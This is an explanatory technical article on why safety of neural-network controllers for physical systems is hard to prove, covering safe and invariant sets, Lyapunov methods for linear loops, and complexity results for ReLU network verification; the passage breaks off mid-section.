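# Why a neural-network controller's safety is hard to prove, and how safe sets and backup controllers get around it

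## Plants, controllers and what a proof of safety must show

A feedback controller is a device or program that repeatedly measures a physical system and sends it a command after each measurement. Thermostats, cruise controls and drone autopilots are examples. For most of the history of control engineering, controllers chose their commands using a formula that an engineer had written down and could analyse. Neural networks have also been used in control since the 1960s (Everett, 2021, *Neural Network Verification in Control*), and better hardware and training methods have since made them far more attractive. A trained network can fly a drone well in every test its makers run, but proving that it will never steer the drone into a forbidden state is a different and much harder task.

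Control engineers call the physical system the *plant*. Its *state*, x, is the list of numbers that matter for what happens next: for a drone, its position, velocity, orientation and rate of turn. A rule f gives the plant's next state from its current state and the command, and the controller π is the function that turns the current state into that command. The plant and the controller, each acting on the other at every step, form the *closed loop*. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write it as

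x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

where t counts time steps, each perhaps a tenth of a second long. Once someone has fixed f and π, the starting state determines the whole future. Safety then becomes a question about what happens when one function, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), acts on its own output over and over.

The networks are mostly *ReLU networks*. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) defines these as layers of neurons, each layer feeding the next. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums the results and adds a constant to get z. It then outputs either z itself or max(z, 0), the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. As long as no ReLU switches between zero and positive output, the network's output is a linear function of its input, so the network as a whole is linear on each of many pieces. Each piece is easy to understand, but there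 can be very many of them, and the closed loop can switch between them at every step.

### A vehicle and a wall

Take a vehicle driving straight at a wall. Its state is the distance d to the wall and the speed v, and the controller chooses a braking strength between zero and a maximum b. The vehicle must never pass the wall, so every state with d ≥ 0 is allowed.

At full braking the vehicle needs v/b seconds to stop, and in that time it covers v²/(2b) metres. With b = 5 metres per second squared, a vehicle at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres. If it is 30 metres from the wall at that speed, it has broken no rule yet, but it will hit the wall at 10 metres per second even if it brakes as hard as it can. The states that some controller can still save are those with

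v² ≤ 2bd.

Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, derive the same condition for a car approaching a stop sign, and use it to prove that their controller never passes the sign, however long it drives. The reason it works is short. Under full braking the speed falls at rate b and the distance falls at rate v, so v² and 2bd both shrink at the rate 2bv, and their difference stays constant until the vehicle stands still. A vehicle that satisfies the inequality when it starts to brake therefore satisfies it until it stops. (A controller that acts only at intervals has to begin braking a little earlier, by a margin that depends on the interval.)

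Now put a very small neural network in charge, one with two ReLU neurons:

braking = b · [max(31 − d, 0) − max(30 − d, 0)].

The controller ignores speed. It coasts until the wall is 31 metres away, applies the brakes gradually over the next metre, and brakes fully from 30 metres on. If it reads the distance continuously and starts at least 31 metres away, it stops the vehicle in time whenever the initial speed v satisfies v² ≤ 305, or up to about 17.5 metres per second. If the vehicle starts 200 metres away at 20 metres per second, it hits the wall at nearly 10 metres per second, even though it had 160 metres more than it needed to stop.

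Four different sets of states are in play here, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

The *allowed set* contains the states that the requirement permits. It depends on nothing else, and it has no information in it about brakes.

An *invariant set* is one that the closed loop never leaves once inside: if x is in the set, so is g(x). A proof of safety requires an invariant set that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, as *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) states in its account of controller design. Invariance alone is not enough, because the set of all states, including crashes, is trivially invariant.

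The *safe region of a controller* is the set of starting states from which the controller keeps the system in the allowed set forever. It is the largest invariant set inside the allowed set.

A *safe set* for the plant is a set of states from which at least one available command leads to a next state that is also in the set. This definition does not specify a controller. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, call such a set controlled invariant and define the largest one as the union of all of them. The union is itself a safe set because each state in it belongs to at least one of those sets, and a command that keeps the next state in that set also keeps it in the union. Smaller safe sets can be useful too. In the wall example, v² ≤ bd defines a safe set that is more cautious than necessary.

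| Set | What it depends on | In the wall example, with b = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowed set | The requirement | d ≥ 0 |
| An invariant set | Plant and controller | The vehicle standing still, at any d ≥ 0 |
| Safe region of the two-neuron network | Requirement, plant and controller | v² ≤ 305 from beyond 31 metres; v² ≤ 10d from within 30 metres |
| Largest safe set | Requirement and plant | v² ≤ 10d |

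A controller's safe region always lies inside the plant's largest safe set, because the controller's own commands keep the plant safe from every state in that region. The plant's physics makes the largest safe set smaller than the allowed set, and training can't change that. The gap between the largest safe set and the network's safe region comes from the network, and a better controller could close it.

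The literature uses the term "safe set" inconsistently. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (2023) uses it for the admissible states with the obstacles removed, which is the allowed set, and then checks whether the closed loop keeps that set invariant. This check is sensible for some systems, but no controller can pass it for the vehicle and the wall, because the allowed set contains states from which a collision is unavoidable. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) draws a distinction that matters more in practice, between checking one fixed controller over a limited time and finding a set in which safety does not depend on any specific control law.

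### Four questions about a network controller

"Is this network safe?" can mean at least four things, and they get harder in this order:

1. Is the network's output acceptable for every input in some given set?
2. Does the closed loop stay in the allowed set for T steps, from every start in a given set?
3. Does it stay there forever, from every start in that set?
4. What is the controller's whole safe region?

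The output question concerns only the network, not the plant. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) states it as an implication: if the input lies in a set X, then the output lies in a set Y. For the two-neuron network, one such question is whether it brakes fully at every distance from 0 to 30 metres. It does, because both terms in the bracket are linear over that range and their difference is exactly 1.

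The proof is correct and the property is sensible, but the vehicle still crashes from 20 metres per second. Commands that are acceptable at each state can still produce an unacceptable trajectory, so it is easy to pick a property that sounds like safety but doesn't guarantee it. This gap has also mattered for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers have compressed an early prototype of it into neural networks, and *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports that verification of the closed loop, including the aircraft, found the compressed version unsafe.

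Whether the loop stays safe for T steps depends on the plant as well as the controller. The *reachable set* is the set of all states the closed loop can be in at a given time, over all permitted starting states. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2018) takes the union of these sets from step 0 to step k, and counts the loop as safe over that period if every state in the union satisfies the requirement. A typical test case comes from the yearly competition for closed-loop verification tools described in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). A network with five layers of 20 neurons runs a car's adaptive cruise control, and the car ahead suddenly slows down. The tools have to show that for the next 5 seconds the gap never falls below 10 metres plus the distance the following car would cover in 1.4 seconds at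 its current speed. The network issues a new command every tenth of a second, so T is 50. The range of starting states is small, with the gap between 79 and 100 metres and each car's speed varying by only 0.2 metres per second.

This is harder than checking the network alone because the network's output at one step affects its input at the next. Exact reachable sets are usually infeasible to compute, so the tools compute sets that are somewhat too large. Everett points out that the excess compounds over time.

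Even a correct answer for T steps can mislead. The vehicle that starts 200 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second hits it after about 10.5 seconds. A check of the first 10 seconds would find no collision, even though the collision had already been unavoidable for more than a second and a half.

A proof of safety must therefore cover all future time. Schilling and Zimmermann ask the reverse question, whether any permitted start leads to a bad state, however many steps it takes. With no cap on the number of steps, a tool that computes reachable sets may never finish, and they prove that no algorithm answers the question for every ReLU network and plant. Individual cases can still be proved safe, usually by finding a suitable invariant set, which replaces infinitely many steps with a condition on a single one.

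The answer to the last question is a set rather than a yes or no. Proving that the loop stays safe forever from one box of starts shows that the box lies inside the safe region, but not how far the region extends beyond it. In practice people settle for an inner approximation, a smaller set that is certain to lie within the region. Much of the literature does this for a related set, the *region of attraction*, which Li and colleagues define as the set of starts from which the loop converges to its target state. A start in the region of attraction can still be unsafe, since a drone might clip a building on the way and still settle at its target.

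### Why simulation cannot answer them

Each simulation run covers one initial state out of a continuum, so some states always go untested. This might not matter much if the controller behaved almost the same at neighbouring states, but a ReLU network can behave differently within a thin region between tested states, and only its weights limit how thin that region can be.

Suppose the network in the wall example updates its command ten times a second and has a few extra neurons that release the brakes whenever the speed is between 10 and 10.001 metres per second. (Four ReLU neurons can produce a bump of that width, and one more can subtract it from the braking command.) Full braking reduces the speed by half a metre per second at each step, so a slowing vehicle nearly always skips the band. But of the starts at 11 to 16 metres per second, all of which the original network handles safely, about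 one in 500 lands inside it. The brakes then release, the speed stays constant, and the vehicle hits the wall at 10 metres per second. A hundred random simulations would miss this failure about four times in five. If the band were a thousand times narrower, only about one start in 500,000 would land in it, and because the band can always be narrower still, no number of safe simulations can rule out this kind of failure.

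Nobody would build that network on purpose, and I am not aware of any reason to expect

 training to produce exactly this flaw. But training does not forbid it either, and a proof has to exclude it.

Simulation is still very good at finding failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers algorithms for doing this in systems too complex for formal verification. Verification tools use simulation too. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe how CORA, one of the competing tools, first simulates random runs to look for a violation and attempts a proof only if it finds none. Simulation can also contribute to a proof if there is a guaranteed bound on how far neighbouring trajectories drift apart, because the bound covers the starting states that were not simulated.

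A verifier is a program that checks whether a property holds. Liu and colleagues call a verifier *sound* if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds", so a sound verifier never approves an unsafe system. Approving a controller because a thousand simulations went well is unsound. They call a verifier *complete* if it never returns "unknown" and every "violated" is a real violation. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

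Most practical tools keep soundness and give up some completeness by using an *over-approximation*, a simpler set or bound that is guaranteed to contain the true one but may be too large. If the larger set contains no forbidden state, neither does the true set. If it does contain one, the true set may or may not, so safety is still undecided.

The two-neuron network shows how loose such a bound can be. For distances from 0 to 30 metres, the first term in its bracket lies between 1 and 31 and the second between 0 and 30. Subtracting these ranges ignores that both terms depend on the same d, and gives braking between −29 and 31 times the maximum, when it is actually at the maximum throughout. Cutting the distances into pieces tightens the bound. On a piece w metres wide, the same arithmetic gives a range from 1 − w to 1 + w, so 300 pieces of 10 centimetres are enough to prove that the network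 always brakes at 90 per cent or more.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, uses much tighter bounds that do keep track of such dependencies, but it relies on the same kind of splitting when a bound is inconclusive, and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. Its possible answers are "verified", "falsified" and "unknown", and the last of these is what comes back when the time limit runs out before every piece has been settled.

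## Why a linear controller's safe region is easy to compute

When the plant and the controller are both linear, a verifier needs none of this splitting. A linear plant follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where u is the command and A and B are fixed matrices. A linear controller sets u = Kx, so each command is a weighted sum of the state's entries. Together they give

x(t+1) = (A + BK) x(t).

We call this matrix M. Engineers measure the state x as a deviation from the target, so the target is x = 0. The state after t steps is Mᵗx(0), so the powers of M determine how the system evolves from any starting state.

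Whether every trajectory settles at the target then depends on M's eigenvalues, the numbers λ for which Mv = λv for some nonzero vector v. (If λ is complex, the state rotates as it grows or shrinks.) Peet's *State-Space Theory* states the test as a theorem: the loop is stable if and only if every eigenvalue has absolute value below 1. The test works because Mᵗx(0) is a sum of terms such as λᵗ and tλᵗ⁻¹, which all go to zero when |λ| < 1 (Chen, *Stability*).

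Take a cart on a track. Its distance from the centre is x1, its velocity is x2, and the motor adds u to the velocity at each step. With a prime for the next value, the loop is

x1′ = x1 + x2, x2′ = x2 + u, u = −0.25·x1 − x2.

Substituting the command gives x2′ = −0.25·x1, so M = [[1, 1], [−0.25, 0]], written row by row. Its eigenvalues solve λ² − λ + 0.25 = 0, or (λ − 0.5)² = 0. Both are 0.5, so the loop is stable.

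Suppose x1, x2 and u must all stay between −1 and 1. The starting state (1, 0.5) and its command of −0.75 are within these limits, but one step later the cart is at 1.5, past the end of the track. Stable loops can overshoot, so the eigenvalue test alone does not prove that the controller is safe.

### An ellipsoid from one equation

The usual next step is to solve the *Lyapunov equation*

P = MᵀPM + Q

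for the matrix P. The engineer picks Q, which has to be symmetric with xᵀQx > 0 for every nonzero x. The identity matrix I will do. If the loop is stable, the equation has exactly one solution, and xᵀPx is also positive for every nonzero x.

The function V(x) = xᵀPx is a kind of squared distance from the target. Multiplying the equation by xᵀ on the left and x on the right gives V(Mx) = V(x) − xᵀQx, so V falls at every step until the state reaches zero. The states with V(x) ≤ c form an ellipsoid, and no trajectory can leave it, because leaving would require V to rise. Each value of c gives one such invariant set, and the sets are nested.

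This method works on every stable loop, because a linear system is stable if and only if some quadratic function of this kind proves it (lecture notes *Linear quadratic Lyapunov theory*, 2019). Finding the function also takes little computation. The equation is linear in the entries of P, of which n(n+1)/2 are distinct for a plant with n state variables. A general-purpose solver would need on the order of n⁶ operations, but methods that exploit the equation's structure need only about n³. For the continuous-time version of the equation, *Mixed-precision algorithms for solving the Sylvester matrix equation* (2025) gives a count of 35n³, which is about 60,000 operations for a drone with 12 state variables and 35 million for a plant with 100. A laptop can do either calculation in a fraction of a second.

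For the cart, with Q = I and P = [[a, b], [b, c]], the equation reduces to a = 1.25b, c = a + 1 and b = c/8 + 2. The solution is

P = (1/27) [[85, 68], [68, 112]].

The last step is to find the largest ellipse that respects the limits. Each limit has the form |aᵀx| ≤ b, where a is a row of weights, and the largest value of aᵀx on the ellipse xᵀPx ≤ c is √(c·aᵀP⁻¹a). The limit therefore holds throughout the ellipse as long as c is at most b²/(aᵀP⁻¹a). *Robust-to-Dynamics Optimization* (Ahmadi and Günlük, 2018) takes the smallest of these values over all the limits. Here P⁻¹ = (3/544) [[112, −68], [−68, 85]]. The controller computes u from x, so the limit on the command is also a limit on the state, with weights −0.25 and −1.

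| Quantity that must stay between −1 and 1 | aᵀP⁻¹a | Largest level c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position x1 | 21/34 | 34/21, about 1.62 |
| Velocity x2 | 15/32 | 32/15, about 2.13 |
| Command u | 87/272 | 272/87, about 3.13 |

The position limit binds first. From any start with xᵀPx ≤ 34/21, the cart respects all three limits forever.

The ellipse leaves out some safe states, though. From (1, 0), where V is about 3.15, the cart moves to (1, −0.25), (0.75, −0.25) and then (0.5, −0.19), and it never breaks a limit. It enters the ellipse after two steps, which guarantees its safety from then on, but the ellipse alone doesn't guarantee that (1, 0) is safe.

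### The exact safe region

An engineer can compute the controller's whole safe region, not just an ellipsoid inside it. Ossareh and Kolmanovsky (2023), in *On Complexity Bounds for the Maximal Admissible Set of Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, credit Gilbert and Tan with showing in 1991 that, under mild conditions, this region is a polytope, a shape with finitely many flat sides.

The procedure starts with the states that satisfy the limits now. It then requires that the limits still hold one step later, then two steps later, and so on. Since the state after k steps is Mᵏx, each requirement is another linear inequality in the starting state. Before adding a round of inequalities, the procedure maximises each new expression over the current polytope to check whether the round would remove any states. Each maximisation is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve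 quickly. If no maximum exceeds its limit, the procedure stops.

It is safe to stop there, after finitely many steps. If the requirements for steps 0 to r imply those for step r+1, then any state x in the polytope respects the limits at steps 1 to r+1. The next state, Mx, therefore respects them at its own steps 0 to r, so it is also in the polytope. This makes the polytope invariant, so no later step can remove anything from it.

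The cart needs only one round of new inequalities. One step ahead, the position is x1 + x2, the velocity is −0.25·x1 and the command is −0.25·x2. The last two are within their limits automatically, so the only new requirement is |x1 + x2| ≤ 1. Two steps ahead, the position is 0.75·x1 + x2, which equals 0.75·(x1 + x2) + 0.25·x2 and so cannot exceed 1 in size. The velocity and command are smaller still. The procedure stops with a hexagon:

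|x1| ≤ 1, |x2| ≤ 1, |x1 + x2| ≤ 1.

(The original limit on the command has become redundant, since 0.25·x1 + x2 = 0.25·(x1 + x2) + 0.75·x2.)

The states that satisfy all the limits at the start cover an area of 3.75. The hexagon covers 3, and the ellipse covers about 1.96, roughly two-thirds of the hexagon. The hexagon is also the plant's largest safe set. The next position is x1 + x2 whatever the motor does, so no controller, neural or not, could keep the system within its limits if it starts outside the hexagon.

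A reader can confirm by hand that the hexagon is invariant. Its corners are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1) and their mirror images through the centre. One step takes the first three to (1, −0.25), (1, 0) and (0, 0.25), which all lie in the hexagon, and by symmetry so do the images of the other three. Every other state in the hexagon is a weighted average of the corners, and M sends it to the same weighted average of their images, which is also in the hexagon. Three multiplications therefore prove that every state starting in the hexagon stays safe at every later step. This works because the same linear rule applies at every state. With a neural-network controller, simulating the corners would prove nothing about the states between them.

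The same property limits how many steps ahead the procedure has to check. For the cart, M³ = 0.75M − 0.25I, so the value of any weighted sum of the state's entries three steps ahead is 0.75 times its value one step ahead minus 0.25 times its present value. If both of those values lie between −1 and 1, so does the value at step three. The same argument applies to every later step, so the procedure doesn't have to check past step two. Ossareh and Kolmanovsky use this to derive a general upper bound on the number of steps. On 16,000 random stable loops with up to eight state variables, the bound was exact at least half the time.

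Ahmadi and Günlük instead use ellipsoids to bound the number of steps. They take one ellipsoid that contains the whole allowed set and one that fits inside it, then work out how many steps the loop needs to shrink the first into the second. For the cart, this kind of argument gives ten steps, which is far more than needed but still finite. Computing their bound takes polynomial time. Computing the whole polytope does too, if every eigenvalue is at most some fixed number below 1 in magnitude.

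The procedure is guaranteed to stop if the loop is stable, the allowed set is bounded, and the target lies strictly inside that set. Ahmadi and Günlük give a counterexample for each condition, showing that the guarantee fails without it. For example, a loop that rotates the state by about 37 degrees at every step without shrinking it fails the stability condition. If the allowed set is a square, the procedure keeps cutting slivers off the corners forever, and the true safe region is a disc. Without stability, even deciding whether a single given starting state stays safe is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Linearity alone therefore doesn't make the problem easy, though few engineers would want to certify an unstable loop.

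The amount of computation depends on the eigenvalues and the number of state variables. *On maximal positive invariant set computation for rank-deficient linear systems* (Gheorghe, Ioan and colleagues, 2026) compares two linear controllers on the same two-variable plant. With eigenvalues of 0.48 and 0.83, the procedure stops after 3 rounds. With 0.7 and 0.95, it takes 7, as expected when the loop settles more slowly. The paper also tests the standard procedure on chains of masses joined by springs. The computation grows steeply from about 16 state variables, and with 20 the polytope has 1,496 inequalities. An ellipsoid for the same plant takes 210 numbers to describe, so engineers still use ellipsoids on larger plants, even though they leave out part of the safe region.

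The exact method also works with some uncertainty about the plant. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (Wang and Axehill, 2026) extends it to loops where M can vary within a known family of matrices and a bounded disturbance acts on the state.

### When one linear rule is no longer enough

Real plants are seldom exactly linear, but near the target, a smooth nonlinear plant behaves almost like its linear approximation. *Linear quadratic Lyapunov theory* includes a proof that if the approximation is stable, the true system also settles from nearby starting states. The proof constructs an ellipsoid of such states, whose width is inversely proportional to the bound on the nonlinear part. Another option is to treat everything nonlinear as a disturbance. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based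 control*, note that this is valid whenever the linear prediction plus a bounded disturbance covers the true next state, for every allowed state and command. If the plant is strongly nonlinear, the disturbance has to be large, which may leave little or no safe region.

Saturation causes trouble even when the plant is linear. Every motor has a maximum force, and a command for more produces only that maximum. Consider a plant with one state variable, x′ = 2x + u, where x′ is the next state, and the controller u = −1.5x. The closed loop is x′ = 0.5x, so every start converges according to the eigenvalue test. Now clip the command to between −1 and 1. From 1.1 the state grows to 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 and beyond. Requiring the command to stay within its limits avoids this error, but it certifies only the starts with |x| ≤ 2/3, although everything strictly between −1 and 1 converges. *Finite-Time Computation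 of Polyhedral Input-Saturated Output-Admissible Sets* (2023) certifies some of the excluded starts by treating saturation as part of the dynamics. The resulting sets can be much larger, but the loop is then linear only on separate pieces, and the true safe region is generally not convex, so a state between two safe states may be unsafe.

A clipped linear controller is in fact a small ReLU network. Clipping z to between −1 and 1 gives

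max(z + 1, 0) − max(z − 1, 0) − 1,

which takes two ReLU neurons. Model predictive control, a standard industrial method in which the controller solves an optimisation problem at every step, also gives a loop made of linear pieces when the plant is linear and the cost quadratic. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, proves that no algorithm can decide stability for all such loops. So it would be a mistake to think of this as old controllers that engineers can prove safe against new ones that they can't. The easy case is a loop with one linear rule, and plenty of conventional controllers fall outside it. Networks usually have far more pieces than these controllers, which makes a difficulty that was already there much worse.

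The argument can fail when there is more than one piece. Suppose one rule sends (x1, x2) to (0, 2·x1) and another sends it to (2·x2, 0). Each rule alone brings every state to zero within two steps, and all its eigenvalues are 0. But a loop that alternates between them takes (1, 0) to (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), growing without limit. The eigenvalues of the separate pieces do not determine the loop's behavior, because the order in which it visits the pieces also matters. With three pieces there are up to 3ᵀ orders over T steps, each with its own product of matrices in place of the single power Mᵀ.

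## Why checking a network for a single step is already hard

The number of linear pieces in a ReLU network makes even a single step hard to check. The check must determine whether any permitted input gives a forbidden output, where linear inequalities describe both. For example, does any distance between 0 and 30 metres give braking below 90 per cent? Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, call this the reachability problem, although it involves no plant and no passage of time.

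Adding a linear plant does not change the kind of problem. Two ReLU neurons can carry a state variable through a layer unchanged, as max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0), so a slightly larger ReLU network can output the next state Ax + Bπ(x) directly. Checking whether some permitted state leads to a forbidden one in a single step is therefore still a matter of checking a ReLU network's outputs.

### NP-completeness

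NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of operations is at most some fixed power of the input's length. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of deciding whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

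A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is *NP-complete*. Tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for all the others. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026.

To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, it is enough to translate a known NP-complete problem into it. The usual choice is *3-SAT*, which is about logical formulas such as

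(p or q or r) and (not p or not q or r).

Each bracket is a *clause*, and each clause contains three *literals*, each a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. In this example, setting p to true and q and r to false works. With hundreds of variables, there are far too many choices to try them all.

### A logical formula inside a network

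The translation gives the network one input per variable, between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The literal "not p" becomes 1 − p. Writing ReLU(z) for max(z, 0), each clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − sum of its literals).

If all three literals are 0, this equals 0. If at least one is 1, their sum is at least 1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause gives 1.

The difficulty is that inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. Set every input to one half, and every literal is one half too. Each clause then has a sum of 1.5 and gives 1, whatever the formula. Without some way to exclude such inputs, every formula would look satisfiable. The translation therefore adds another small component, or *gadget*, for each variable:

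x − ReLU(2x − 1).

This equals x when x is at most one half and 1 − x when x is larger, so on the interval from 0 to 1 it is zero only at 0 and 1.

The network's output y is the sum of the clause values minus the sum of these gadgets' outputs. With m clauses, y is at most m, and it reaches m only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. In the example, the input (1, 0, 0) gives the maximum, 2, while setting every input to 1/2 gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

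Suppose the safety requirement forbids outputs of m or more. Finding a violation then means finding an assignment that satisfies the formula, and proving the network safe means proving that no such assignment exists. The network is easy to build because it needs only one hidden layer, with one neuron per clause and two per variable. A verifier that always answered correctly in polynomial time, even if only for networks with one hidden layer, would therefore solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP in polynomial time.

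Anyone can confirm a safety violation by running the network once on the input that causes it. But no known form of proof is always short for safe networks, because it would also give a short proof for every unsatisfiable formula, which no known proof method does.

### The 2017 proof and its repair

Guy Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness result in 2017, in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. The result is correct, but Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both halves of the proof. They fixed the gaps in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) and expanded on the fixes a year later.

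The proof of hardness had a faulty gadget. Katz and colleagues used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), for a small number ε, and claimed that its output lies between 0 and ε only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. In fact the output lies in that range for every x between 0 and 1, and at one half it is exactly 0. The input with one half everywhere therefore passes, and the construction classes every formula as satisfiable. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with a gadget that is x − ReLU(2x − 1) with the sign reversed. (Katz and colleagues repaired this part differently in an extended version of their paper.)

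The other half of the proof has to show that the problem is in NP. The original argument was to guess a bad input, run the network on it and check the output, but it put no limit on how many digits the input's real numbers might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which neurons are active, meaning that their ReLU passes its input on unchanged. Once that pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can determine in polynomial time whether any bad input produces the pattern. A standard result about linear programs then limits how many digits such an input needs.

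The repaired argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU neurons. With k of them there are at most 2ᵏ patterns, so for any fixed k the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs there are. Few other restrictions make the problem easier. Sälzer and Lange prove that it stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. It also stays NP-hard if no neuron has more than two nonzero incoming weights, or if every weight and bias takes one of three values (one negative, one positive, and zero).

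### Counting the pieces

Not every pattern can occur, and with few inputs most of them can't. Consider one hidden layer and two inputs. Each neuron switches between active and inactive along a straight line in the plane of inputs, and within any region between the lines the network is linear. A new line crosses each existing line at most once, so the k-th line passes through at most k regions and cuts each of them in two. Starting from one region, 64 neurons give at most

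1 + (1 + 2 + … + 64) = 2,081 pieces.

With d inputs, the lines become flat surfaces with one dimension fewer than the input space. The n neurons can then produce at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) patterns, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. A drone typically has 12 state variables, and with 12 inputs and 64 neurons the maximum is about 4.2 × 10¹². The geometry therefore excludes nearly all of the 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) patterns but can still leave trillions.

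A program that checked a million pieces per second would finish the two-input network in about two milliseconds, but could take seven weeks to finish the 12-input network.

A second layer multiplies the possible number of pieces. Within one piece of the first layer, the inputs to the second layer are linear functions of the state, so 64 more neurons can divide that piece into as many parts as the first layer divided the whole space. With two hidden layers, the upper limits become about 4.3 million pieces for two inputs and 1.8 × 10²⁵ for 12, though a particular network may have far fewer.

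### Whether a small number of inputs helps

The translation from 3-SAT needs one input for every variable in the formula, so the hard networks it produces have hundreds of inputs. Many controllers have fewer than twenty, and at that size the hardness partly disappears. If the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed, the number of pieces grows at most as a fixed power of the number of neurons, so a verifier that checks each piece runs in polynomial time.

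But the exponent grows with d. With 12 inputs and one hidden layer, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the number of pieces by roughly 4,000. A much better algorithm would take f(d)·nᶜ steps, where f(d) may be enormous but c is the same for every d. Complexity theorists call a problem with such an algorithm *fixed-parameter tractable* and call the class of these problems FPT.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that verification almost certainly has no such algorithm. They start from the clique problem in the Facebook example, which is to find k people among n who are all friends with each other. Trying every group of k takes about nᵏ steps, and nobody has found an algorithm that takes f(k)·nᶜ. Problems at least as hard as clique in this sense are called *W[1]-hard*, and the assumption that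 they have no fixed-parameter algorithm is written FPT ≠ W[1].

Froese and colleagues translate clique into a basic verification question: does a network with one hidden layer ever give a positive output? The hard part was keeping the number of inputs proportional to k, regardless of the number of people, so that an f(d)·nᶜ verifier would give an f(k)·nᶜ algorithm for clique. More layers make the problem harder, since with h hidden layers it is hard for the class W[h], which is believed to grow with h. If the depth is unlimited, the question is NP-hard even for networks with a single input.

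Froese and colleagues show that approximating a network's maximum output within any constant factor is just as hard in this sense. But some questions become easier when the network has few inputs. For example, deciding whether a network with one hidden layer can give the same output for two different input vectors is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs.

### Whether the hard networks depend on exact weights

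The networks built from formulas have round numbers as weights, and the answer depends on whether the output reaches exactly m. Trained networks don't look like this. A little random noise in the weights might destroy the structure that makes the constructed networks hard to check.

The simplex method for linear programs is a good precedent for this hope. It takes exponential time on specially constructed problems but is fast on nearly all others. Spielman and Teng explained why in 2004 by showing that the method is fast on average once small random noise is added to any problem, including the constructed ones.

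Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that exact verification has no such guarantee. In this model, an adversary picks a network with weights no larger than 1, and then independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) shifts every weight and bias. If some verifier were always correct and ran in polynomial expected time for every network the adversary could pick, randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with only a small chance of error. Few complexity theorists believe this is possible, and the assumption that it isn't is written NP ⊄ BPP.

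In the simple translation, a satisfiable formula and an unsatisfiable one may differ by a single clause, while the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of weights, so in a large network the noise would hide the difference. To avoid this, Soltanalian starts from a theorem by Johan Håstad, which shows that it is NP-hard to tell formulas that can be fully satisfied from formulas where every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses.

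With four neurons per clause, the network's maximum output is exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. This maximum is m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 0.3m for a badly unsatisfiable one. Putting the safety threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side. The expected shift from the noise also grows in proportion to m, but it is at most about 0.009m. The probability that the noise changes the answer is below e^(−m/8), which is less than one in 2,900 for the smallest networks in the proof and shrinks quickly as m grows.

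Soltanalian tested the effect of the growing margin numerically, on networks made of separate blocks of clauses. The margin guarantees the answer only below a certain noise level. When only one block makes the difference between safe and unsafe, that level falls from 0.00115 for one block to 0.0000085 for 128, but it stays at about 0.0011 when every block contributes.

The noise is small compared with the weights, and the theorem still concerns networks that an adversary chose. It shows that messy weights alone do not make verification easy, but it does not show that networks with messy weights are usually hard to verify.

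### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Until October 2026, many lower bounds in this area depended on the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables.

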